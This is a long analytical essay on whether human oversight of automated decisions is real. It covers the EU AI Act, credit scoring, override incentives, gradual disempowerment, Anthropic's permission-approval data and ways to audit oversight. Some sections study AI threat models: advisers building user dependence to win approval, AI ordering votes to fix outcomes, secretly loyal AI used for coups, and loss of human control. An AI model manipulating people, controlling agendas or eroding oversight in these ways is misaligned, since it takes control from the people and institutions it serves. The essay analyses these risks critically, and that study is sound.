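The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even when a person makes the final decision.

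Article 14 is mainly about how the developer builds the system. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its outputs, "disregard, override or reverse" a particular one, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A developer can help with this by showing how uncertain a score is, but it doesn't control how many files the lender expects each employee to close.

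Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes closer to addressing the problem of an employee who is afraid to override a system, though the Act does not specify whether someone has "authority" if she can reject a score but expects a bad appraisal for doing so.

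Neither article applies to credit scoring yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them in July. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring, recruitment and other uses that the Act lists as high-risk. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

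A private lender that introduces its system before December 2027 will have to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to introduce systems early and then avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amendments did not change the GDPR or the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In November 2025, the European Commission had separately proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, according to PPC Land.

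### One lender, different answers

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year and buys a score for each from a credit bureau. Its software turns each score into a recommendation, and its employees override 100 of the recommendations, or 1%.

That figure is weak evidence of whether the score is decisive under the SCHUFA judgment, which depended on how often a low score led to a refusal. Suppose the software recommends refusing 500 people. If all 100 overrides approve people from this group, the lender refuses 400 of them, or 80%, which may not be "almost all cases". If employees override both recommendations at the same rate, the lender refuses 495, or 99%. If employees use all their overrides to refuse people the software would have approved, the lender refuses all 500.

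Even 99% would not prove that the score caused the refusals. An employee and a credit bureau may both react to the same unpaid debts, and would then agree even if the employee never saw the score.

Now suppose the lender has two offices, each with a 1% override rate for both recommendations. In the careful office, employees spend fifteen minutes on each file and can override the software by writing a short note. They rarely do, because its recommendations are usually sensible. In the rushed office, employees spend thirty seconds on each file and managers count overrides against them in appraisals. The table shows how each test would probably apply, assuming all of these laws covered the lender and were in force.

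| Test | Careful office | Rushed office |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment, applied to the credit bureau | The score may be an automated decision | The score is probably an automated decision |
| Article 22, as the Amsterdam court applied it to Uber | The employees probably decide | The software probably decides |
| UK 2025 Act | Human involvement is probably meaningful | Human involvement is probably not meaningful |
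| AI Act, Article 14 | Met if the software lets employees understand and override it | Met on the same condition |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Probably met | Unclear, because it depends on what "authority" and "support" mean |

A lender's employees may review each application carefully and still give the credit score a lot of weight. In that case, the bureau might be making automated decisions even though the lender is not. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the bureau, which is useful if the bureau has made a mistake that the lender's employees cannot see.

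The rushed office could comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22. The developer may have provided clear explanations and a working override button, but the managers have made the button risky to use. In the EU, the lender would need one of the three exceptions to continue. In the UK, it could usually continue with the new safeguards.

The result is less certain if the lender calculates the score itself. The CJEU was worried about cases with three parties, in which the bureau knows how the score works and the bank makes the decision. A lender that does both can't send the applicant elsewhere for an explanation, so this reason for treating the score as a separate decision is weaker. However, the judges' broad definition of "decision" could still apply. A court that did not extend the SCHUFA judgment would have to ask what the employees did, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

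None of these tests sets a minimum override rate for human control to count as real. A minimum would be easy to enforce, but lenders could game it. If the law required them to override 5% of recommendations, the careful office would have to reject another 400, whether or not they were wrong.

### Can the law protect an employee who overrides the system?

A regulator can check fairly easily whether software has an override button, but will find it much harder to check whether an employee can use it without harming her career. Her employer writes her appraisals, sets her workload and decides whether to promote her. A manager who wants fewer overrides may get them without a written rule, just by telling the employee that she disagrees with the system "a lot".

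The law can encourage oversight in name only when it reduces a company's obligations because a human is involved. Wilson and colleagues cite a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded some systems in which a person played a role. They argue that this gave companies an incentive to say a human was "in the loop" without explaining what the human did. US rules that require a clinician to sign an insurer's denial are open to a similar objection.

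Governments already regulate how employers reward and punish their staff. Under the GDPR, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. EU road transport law prohibits haulage companies from paying drivers by distance or speed of delivery if this endangers road safety. Lawmakers could similarly forbid lenders from setting targets for how often their employees agree with a score.

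The EU has also passed a law that protects people who override automated systems. Its 2024 directive on platform work covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Platforms must give the people who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them, and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat those people for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, so there is little evidence yet of whether it works. The AI Act does not give the lender's employees this protection.

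A rule like this would lower O, the harm to an employee from overriding a correct recommendation. If it cut O from 3 to 1 in the earlier example, the override threshold would fall from 80% to 60%. The rest of the imbalance comes from paperwork, which a ban on retaliation would not remove.

Such protection cannot be absolute, because an employer must be able to correct someone who regularly overrides good recommendations, as many of the bail judges did. A better rule would let an employer judge the quality of employees' decisions, but the employer would have to treat wrongly accepting a recommendation as seriously as wrongly overriding one. The employer would then have to check some of the recommendations that employees accepted, which few of the organisations in these cases seem to have done.

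Enforcement would still be difficult because an employer can usually find another reason to dismiss someone, such as missed paperwork deadlines. Regulators would have a better chance if they could inspect targets and appraisal forms before anyone was punished. The European Data Protection Supervisor's practical guidance treats an operator's working conditions as part of oversight. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could state that an employee lacks "authority" if her employer penalizes her for using it.

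## Could the same pattern cost humanity control of its institutions?

In all the cases so far, somebody still had real authority. naviHealth's managers could have dropped the length-of-stay target, ICE's leaders chose what their tool could recommend, and European legislators can rewrite the rules on credit scores. Some writers on AI risk worry about a later stage, in which AI recommendations also constrain the managers and legislators, so that nobody can change the rules.

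### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the best-known statement of this worry. In it, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures through steady improvements in AI, even if no AI plots against them.

Large institutions have served people tolerably well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived, although institutions have also produced wars and pollution. Institutions have served people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions also served people because they needed their help. A government that relies on income tax, for example, loses money when its citizens are too ill or too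 poorly educated to work.

If AI became cheaper and better than people at most work, including management, institutions would no longer need people to do that work. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little financial reason to make sure its citizens had a say.

Competition then makes it hard to hold back. A company that insists on human decisions where AI decides better will lose business to rivals that don't, and governments and media companies face the same pressure. Changes in one institution also spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, which weakens the governments that might have restrained them.

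People could keep their formal authority throughout. Citizens would still vote and directors would still sign, but their votes and signatures would have little effect on outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of control to become effectively irreversible. They think it could even end in extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI or a temporary handover of control would not qualify.

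### A board that ignores its AI

80,000 Hours gives the example of corporate boards that try to change direction against their AIs' advice and see share prices plummet because the AIs had a much better strategy.

Imagine that a freight company's AI recommends closing a depot that employs 900 people. The directors have the right to keep it open, and they do. Investors know that companies following their AIs have done better, so they sell, the shares fall by 12%, and shareholders replace two directors at the next annual meeting. The new directors have the same right to reject the AI's recommendations but are much less likely to do so.

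The directors face the loan officer's problem on a larger scale, because O, the harm from overriding a right recommendation, is high for them. But here no manager set the penalty or could remove it. Thousands of investors sold the shares to protect their savings, and no single investor could have prevented the fall by holding on.

The directors may have been willing to accept lower profits to protect the town, so the fall in the share price does not prove that they made a mistake. The gradual disempowerment argument is that competition leaves less and less room for such choices.

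How quickly this would happen depends on how much human decisions slow a company's growth. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. One always follows its AIs and grows by 8% a year, and the other keeps people deciding and grows by 5%. After 20 years, the first group has 64% of their combined business. If the first group grows by 25% a year instead, it has 97%. These rates are invented, and the evidence from real offices is mixed. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm, but Allegheny's screeners were about as accurate as their algorithm, so a rival that replaced them might have gained little in accuracy.

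### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the US research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure this kind of loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, an idea that goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) defines a coalition as decisive if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. A five-person committee that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each set of three members.

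Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three routes by which people could lose influence, which the same committee can illustrate:

- **Human disenfranchisement** means that fewer people decide. If the committee abolishes two seats, any two of the remaining three members can decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.
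- **AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems join the deciding group. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people. The three people can outvote the AIs only if all three agree.
- **AI agenda control** means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. The committee can keep five human members and all ten coalitions.

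In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from that state: the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from every institution that relied on it would be costly and complex.

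### How the order of votes can decide the result

Agenda control can be powerful even when nobody hides an option. Suppose three directors must choose among plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A>B>C, the second B>C>A and the third C>A>B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore go round in a circle, and no plan beats both of the others. If the board votes on two plans at a time, the last vote decides, and whoever sets the order can obtain any winner:

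| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

An AI that prepares the board's papers could put the votes in any of these orders. Every director would vote freely, every vote would have a real majority, and the minutes would show nothing unusual.

The table assumes that directors vote for the plan they prefer at each stage. If they look ahead, the results change. When B faces C first, the second director can see that B would then lose to A, her least favourite, so she votes for C, which goes on to beat A. But each order still produces a different winner, so an AI that could predict how the directors vote could still determine the winner by choosing the order.

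The AI has this power over the result only when majority preferences form a circle. If one plan would beat each of the others, it wins in any order as long as people vote sincerely. To get a different result, the AI would have to leave that plan out, as ICE's tool left out release.

### Where the model's assumptions limit it

Decisive coalitions are easiest to identify where written rules specify who votes on what, but those rules describe only formal authority. On paper, the loan officer in the first example is a decisive coalition of one, because the bank does whatever she chooses. To see that the score has most of the control, an auditor would have to know what she would have chosen without it, and the bank doesn't record that.

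Social choice theory also usually takes people's preferences as given. If an AI persuaded all five committee members to want something new, every coalition would stay the same.

Even the end state, in which only one minimal coalition remains, does not by itself show a loss of control. A jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and nobody would say it had lost control of its verdict. Who belongs to the coalitions therefore matters more than how many there are.

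The mathematics does not estimate how likely the end state is or when it might arrive. Boudreaux thinks it would last, based on predictions about people and AI that could be wrong even if the mathematics is right. He calls the end state hypothetical and says that RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would use the model.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as elections, military force and critical infrastructure. A minimum would stop an organisation from removing people altogether, but it would achieve little if the remaining people were in the loan officer's position. They also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would show more directly whether a loss of human control was permanent.

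### The Chancellor Trap

Rulers had trouble controlling their advisers long before AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that select documents and draft decisions with the ministers and officials who did this for China's emperors, and discusses three episodes.

In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and he later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. He showed the court that disagreeing with him was dangerous, without deceiving anyone, since they could all see the animal.

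Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first. Niu gives the example of a famine report that arrives only after the emperor has approved a military campaign.

The closest parallel to an official who receives an AI system's recommendations comes from the Ming dynasty. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to take all executive power for himself, but no single person could handle the paperwork. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. Emperors could approve it in red ink or redo the work by writing their own, and they usually approved it.

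These episodes show how someone can gain real authority by controlling documents, even though formal authority stays where it was. They are less useful for judging how often this happens, because Niu chose them to illustrate the mechanism. The ministers also had their own ambitions, whereas Niu argues that AI could have a similar effect without any ambition, because checking its work takes too long.

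Niu also looked for modern evidence of this effect in ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu reasoned that governments with more digital services might deal with AI failures internally, before the public noticed. To test this, Niu compared each country's score on a UN index of online government services with whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, recorded any incident there the following year.

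In the main estimate, a rise of 0.1 in a country's score on the online services index, which runs from 0 to 1, is associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. But this estimate rests on only 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method produced a statistically significant result, but it could use only six of the countries. The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per head.

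Even a firm result would not prove concealment. A government could have one publicly recorded failure in a year because it had only one, because it had ten and fixed nine before they did much harm, or because it had ten and hid nine. Niu acknowledges that the more digital governments may simply be safer. The database also covers companies' AI, which a government's online services may hardly affect.

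Niu points out that Australia and the Netherlands both had highly digital governments while serious harm went largely unnoticed. In Australia, the harm came from the Robodebt scheme. The Dutch tax authority used a risk algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and pursued people wrongly classified as high risk. These cases show that a lack of reported problems doesn't rule out serious harm, but we know about them only because they were exposed, so they can't show how common such harm is.

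### How people supervise AI agents

Some of the best current figures on heavy delegation come from AI agents that write and run software. Many of these agents ask the user for permission before they take an action such as deleting files. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

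An approval rate of 97% could be sensible, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic hired a research company to find out whether 1,053 paid testers would notice dangerous ones. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

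At a 97% approval rate, users would refuse 300 out of 10,000 requests. If ten of the 10,000 were dangerous and users noticed them as often as the testers did, users would stop one or two of the ten, and nearly all of their 300 refusals would be for other reasons.

Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default for most users. AI took over a decision that people had been making badly, and by Anthropic's measurements the result was safer. This fits the argument for gradual disempowerment, in which each handover looks reasonable. It is also good evidence that keeping a person in charge of every step can do more harm than good. However, these measurements come from the company that sells the product. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so real users may be more careful than the experiment suggests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes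 themselves.

In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers (64%) said they often approved at least one type of action by their AI agents without looking closely. This was more common among developers who gave their agents more autonomy, so people may scrutinize agents less when they delegate more to them.

But people have not stopped supervising. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. An earlier Anthropic study, described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. They may have handed over the details while keeping control of the direction. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*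 that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

The figures come from programmers, who can usually refuse a request without angering a manager. They show how people stop checking, but not how an institution penalises disagreement.

### Can people take the decisions back?

People who delegate a decision can usually take it back. Poland's government scrapped its profiling tool, and a board can cancel its contract with an AI supplier. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerge. An AI that only gives advice seems especially easy to control, because anyone can ignore it.

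In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) replies that a person can be free to ignore each piece of advice and still lose control over the course of a long relationship. He gives the example of a driver who stops checking her directions because they are usually right. A year later she can't find the way without them, though her goals never changed.

In Oberman's model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

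(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η measures how strongly the latest advice builds reliance and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, a person who starts at zero is following more than half of the advice after eight rounds. If the adviser then stops building reliance, so that η = 0, it takes another 35 rounds for ε to fall by half.

An adviser that is rewarded whenever the person approves of its answer may gain by building reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy is just to answer if the session lasts fifteen rounds, but includes making the person more dependent if it lasts sixteen. An externally set limit on the adviser's influence reduces how much control the person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure restores control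 the person has already lost.

Oberman's result is a proof about a simplified adviser rather than an observation of a real one. His model assumes that people either follow advice or do what they would have done anyway, so it leaves out those who learn from advice and make a better plan. Reliance also does not always grow. Many of Kentucky's judges seem to have gradually returned to their old habits within a few years of the 2011 reform.

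It may be harder for an institution than for an individual to stop relying on AI, because other people have adapted to it. The Hongwu Emperor took power back from his prime minister, but the court soon depended on the secretaries' drafts because somebody had to do the work. A tax office that switched off its AI could have the same trouble if its remaining staff had never assessed a return unaided.

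These replies give good reason to think that taking decisions back becomes harder with time. They do not show that it becomes impossible, which Kulveit and colleagues need for their strongest conclusion.

### Can AI advisers check each other?

An institution could avoid relying on a single AI by buying a second one from a rival company and asking people to review only the cases where the two disagree. Anthropic's automated check is some evidence that AI can supervise AI, since it stopped many more dangerous commands than people did.

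How well this works depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 500 out of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about 25 times and disagree about 950 times, so people will have a chance to catch nearly all the errors. If half of each system's mistakes are shared, both will be wrong 250 times. People will get no warning of those errors, and the lower number of disagreements may look reassuring.

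A second adviser also does little about competition. The freight company could ask five AIs whether closing the depot would raise its profits, and all five could correctly answer yes. Its rivals' AIs would give similar advice, and any company that refused alone would lose money. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its developer intends is not enough. The companies, or a government acting for their employees and customers, would have to agree on limits. AI advisers could help negotiate such an agreement, but only if somebody wanted one.

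### Is it a loss to follow a better adviser?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good for people if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what they want. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could give them more effective control over their situation, so refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". A patient who recovers by following an excellent doctor's advice gets what she wanted, even if she could not have chosen the treatment herself.

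Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which supports part of this objection. They argue that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. By their definition, a bail judge whose goal was public safety would have gained control if following a risk score led her to release safer people.

But the same definition requires people to be able to change their goals. The patient can decide she would rather have a few good months at home than another operation, and a good doctor will help her. The freight company's directors can also change their minds about the depot, but investors will penalise them if the new goal is less profitable, so good advice serves the directors only as long as they want what investors reward.

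Oberman measures power more strictly, by what a person could still secure if the adviser turned against her, whether or not it ever does. By this measure, she loses some power even when she becomes dependent on a perfectly kind adviser. Some people will think this loss trivial if she is healthier and happier. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, but worries more that people could hand over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse.

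### Are today's scores a fair comparison?

Most of the systems in the earlier cases are simple scores or sets of rules, and identifiable people own them. If the organisations that use them leave too little room for human judgement, people arranged it that way, and other people can vote out, sue or dismiss those responsible.

This objection is largely right. None of these cases shows an institution that its own leaders could no longer direct, so they are not direct evidence that humanity could lose control. They do show, more modestly, that people can go along with a system against their own judgement even when it is not especially intelligent. Former naviHealth staff and some of Allegheny's screeners described doing this. A more capable AI would probably increase the pressure to agree, because overriding it would more often be a mistake.

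Evidence is missing for the next step, in which leaders can't change a system that their employees already can't depart from. Competition might cause this, but the argument is still mainly theoretical. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain.

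### Whose aims does the advice serve?

When the freight company's AI recommends closing the depot, the directors may be unable to tell whether the advice is bad, serves someone else's interests, or is right. These possibilities call for different responses.

A misaligned adviser pursues something that nobody wanted. The AI might have learned to maximise next quarter's share price, while the directors care about the next twenty years. Better testing or a second AI with different weaknesses could reveal this. It would also help if directors could reject the advice without losing their seats.

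An adviser can also work as its owner intends while harming the people who rely on it. The supplier might have designed the AI to recommend closures that send business to the supplier's own subsidiary. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that developers could build AI that is secretly loyal to one person. Such an AI could pretend to put the law first. In that case most people would have lost control to a few, and a more accurate AI would only make those few more powerful. The public would need to know who can change the system, and courts or voters would need the power to stop those people.

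The third possibility is that the advice is sound but the directors can no longer check it. Closing the depot may be the right decision, and they may do well for years by following the AI's advice. The danger comes when a software update introduces a fault, or when the company's aims change and the AI's do not. Allegheny's screeners could compensate for a faulty score because they could read the family's records for themselves. To keep a similar ability, the freight company would have to pay analysts to work through some decisions without the AI, even in years when they found nothing wrong. Its competitors could save money by not doing so.

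## What the cases share, and how to test whether human control is real

Paying analysts to check an AI's work helps only if they can recognise a mistake and are free to act on it. The people in the earlier cases differed greatly in how free they were to act.

| Case | Who formally decides | What the system supplies | What disagreement costs | Who set that cost | What is known about overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
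| naviHealth | A case manager extends a stay, a physician ends it | A predicted length of stay | A missed target and, former staff say, possible dismissal | The company | No public count |
| US doctors | The doctor | A diagnosis, a flag or a dose | A written justification and a weaker position in court | Medical boards and juries | No count from practice |
| Home Office (IPIC) | An official | A ranked list of people | Ticking a reason | The Home Office | No public count |
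| Polish job centres | A clerk | One of three profiles | In some offices, a manager's disapproval | Local managers | Some managers forbade them |
| ICE in New York | An officer, then a supervisor | A recommendation, never "release" after June 2017 | Written reasons | ICE | Almost 40% for people rated a low danger in May 2017, then a sharp fall |
| Kentucky bail | A judge | A recommendation to release most defendants | A few words of explanation | The legislature | About half of the recommendations |
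| Allegheny County | A screener and a supervisor | A score, sometimes labelled "mandatory" | A written explanation and, later, monthly reviews | The county | Staff declined to investigate 34% of "mandatory" reports |
| SCHUFA | A lender's employee | A credit score | Unknown | The lender | Low scores led to refusal in "almost all cases" |

In the Polish case, the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Clerks also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to override.

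In five of the eight cases (US doctors, IPIC, ICE, Kentucky and Allegheny), people were expected under the rules or guidance to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it. The organisation using the system usually set the burden of disagreeing, so it could also have reduced it. Medicine is an exception because a hospital cannot decide how a jury will judge its doctors.

People with more to lose from overriding the AI did not always override it less. Kentucky's judges overrode recommendations far more often than users of Anthropic's coding agent refused its requests, even though those users have little to fear from refusing. Frequent overrides did not always improve decisions, either. Allegheny's staff caught many of their tool's errors, but most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm.

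The best counts exist because researchers obtained public agencies' records, in ICE's case through a lawsuit.

### Control over what?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that international law should require such control over each attack. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the phrase then spread without the reference to individual attacks. Some took it to mean control over a whole weapon system, and others control over its critical functions.

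Governments have not yet agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to develop an international instrument but did not commit to making it binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

The same ambiguity arises in an office. An ICE officer could decide whether to release a particular person but had no say over what the tool could recommend.

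In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for control, which they apply to the whole arrangement that produces a decision, including the people, the software and the rules.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that a different situation would lead to a different decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on familiar cases are therefore not enough to show that an arrangement meets the condition.

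An insurer's decisions track a patient's needs if coverage continues while he needs intravenous antibiotics and ends when he no longer needs nursing care. If naviHealth's staff were right that physicians had ended coverage for two patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, those decisions did not track the patients' needs, even if the predicted dates were accurate on average.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The condition is not met if one person understands the system and another understands the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. OQ's loan application had a similar gap between SCHUFA, which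 understood the score, and TeamBank, which refused the loan.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. The reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators, whose aims may be bad. ICE's tool may have met both conditions after June 2017, because identifiable officials understood the change and the tool followed their policy. But someone who thinks the tool should track whether each detainee is dangerous would say that it failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which reasons count.

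Their conditions are more useful for finding out whether anybody is in control than for finding out whether the person who signs the decision is.

### What the person who signs needs

The EDPS briefing concentrates on the person overseeing the system. It takes four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024): a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the system's output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the job. It treats sufficient time and expertise as further measures that support good oversight.

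According to the EDPS, operators with an override button have agency only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer. Having fitting intentions means trying to reduce the risks to the people affected. An employer can undermine these intentions without threatening anyone, and the EDPS gives Robodebt's volume targets as an example.

An office can meet most of these conditions and still provide almost no oversight, as Cigna's doctors did when they signed denials in batches.

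### Two offices with the same override rate

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independence. The agreement rate can be the same in both cases.

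Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two offices each override 5% of the 1,000. Office A picks its 50 overrides at random. Since one recommendation in 20 is wrong, it can expect to catch 2.5 errors and overturn 47.5 correct recommendations. Office B catches 40 errors and overturns only 10 correct recommendations.

| Office | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
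|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Office A | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Office B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Office C | 14 | 14 | 0 | 36 |

Office A's reviewers almost double the number of wrong decisions, and office B's cut it by 60%.

Office C shows what fear can do to skilled reviewers. Signal detection theory, a method of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two qualities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence she wants before she acts. In the usual model,

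d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Office A overrides 5% of both kinds, so its d′ is zero. Office B overrides 80% of the wrong ones and about 1% of the right ones, which gives 0.84 + 2.31, or about 3.15.

Office C's staff have the same sensitivity as office B's, but a mistaken override would harm them so much that they override only one in every 10,000 correct recommendations. With a d′ of 3.15, they would then catch 28% of the errors, or 14 out of 50. An auditor who examined only their overrides would find every one justified and would not see the 36 errors they let through.

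A higher penalty for mistaken overrides shifts the criterion by raising the threshold for overriding, but it need not change sensitivity. Lost skill reduces sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses this distinction to study AI advice. It argues that two systems can produce equally accurate decisions while leading their users to require different amounts of evidence, and its findings suggest that this can affect experts too. Measuring only accuracy and agreement would not reveal the difference.

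### Tests that an outsider could run

A blind reassessment, like the one suggested for job centres, would distinguish these offices. Among 200 files on which staff had agreed with the system, independent experts should find about ten errors in office A and two in office B.

This works only if the experts can establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system whose developer judges fairness by the share of applicants it selects from minority groups. An employer might reasonably define fairness differently, and then its staff and the developer would disagree about which recommendations were wrong. In such cases an auditor should report results under each definition.

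Planted errors avoid part of this difficulty because the tester knows the answer in advance. Security screeners already work with a version of this. Threat Image Projection software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives the screener immediate feedback on whether she noticed. The EDPS recommends such exercises partly because people who rarely see a failure become less vigilant. With 20 planted errors, office A could expect to catch one, office B 16 and office C about six.

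The tester could then give office C's staff similar files in a training session where nothing counted against them. If they caught 16, the gap would suggest that their working conditions were holding them back, although people may also be more alert in training. A tester must use invented or old files, or remove the planted ones before they affect anyone. Staff must also be unable to recognise the test files, since an employee who is afraid to override real recommendations may still override one she knows is a test. Allegheny's software fault showed how staff responded to real errors without any of these problems, but regulators cannot rely on such faults occurring.

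Review time is easier to measure. If a file contains 30 pages and staff approve it in ten seconds, they have not read it. A long review proves much less, because an employee may leave a file open while doing something else. The time needed depends on the task. As the EDPS points out, checking that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. Recording which documents staff opened, as well as how long they took, would help.

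An outsider would need personnel records to learn how disagreeing with the AI affects people's careers. It is better to compare people who made similar mistakes than to compare frequent overriders with everyone else. The second comparison could mislead because some frequent overriders are bad at the job, as the study of hiring managers suggested. What happens to people's pay, appraisals and jobs after a mistaken override indicates O, and what happens after a mistaken agreement indicates F. In an office where nobody dares to override, there may be no punishments to find, so the outsider should also survey staff anonymously.

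Having reviewers decide before they see the recommendation shows whether they change their minds when the system is right or when it is wrong. In a job centre, deciding first could also reveal hidden disagreement. The EDPS suggests that auditors check whether this order would work better in the office they are examining.

The software can be tested without involving staff. In July 2017, someone who entered an invented detainee with the lowest danger and flight-risk ratings into ICE's tool would have found that it could not recommend release. An outsider should also compare the recommendations the tool can make with those available in earlier versions, and examine the categories behind them. Ji argues that an institution that treats need as a predicted cost has already shaped the choice.

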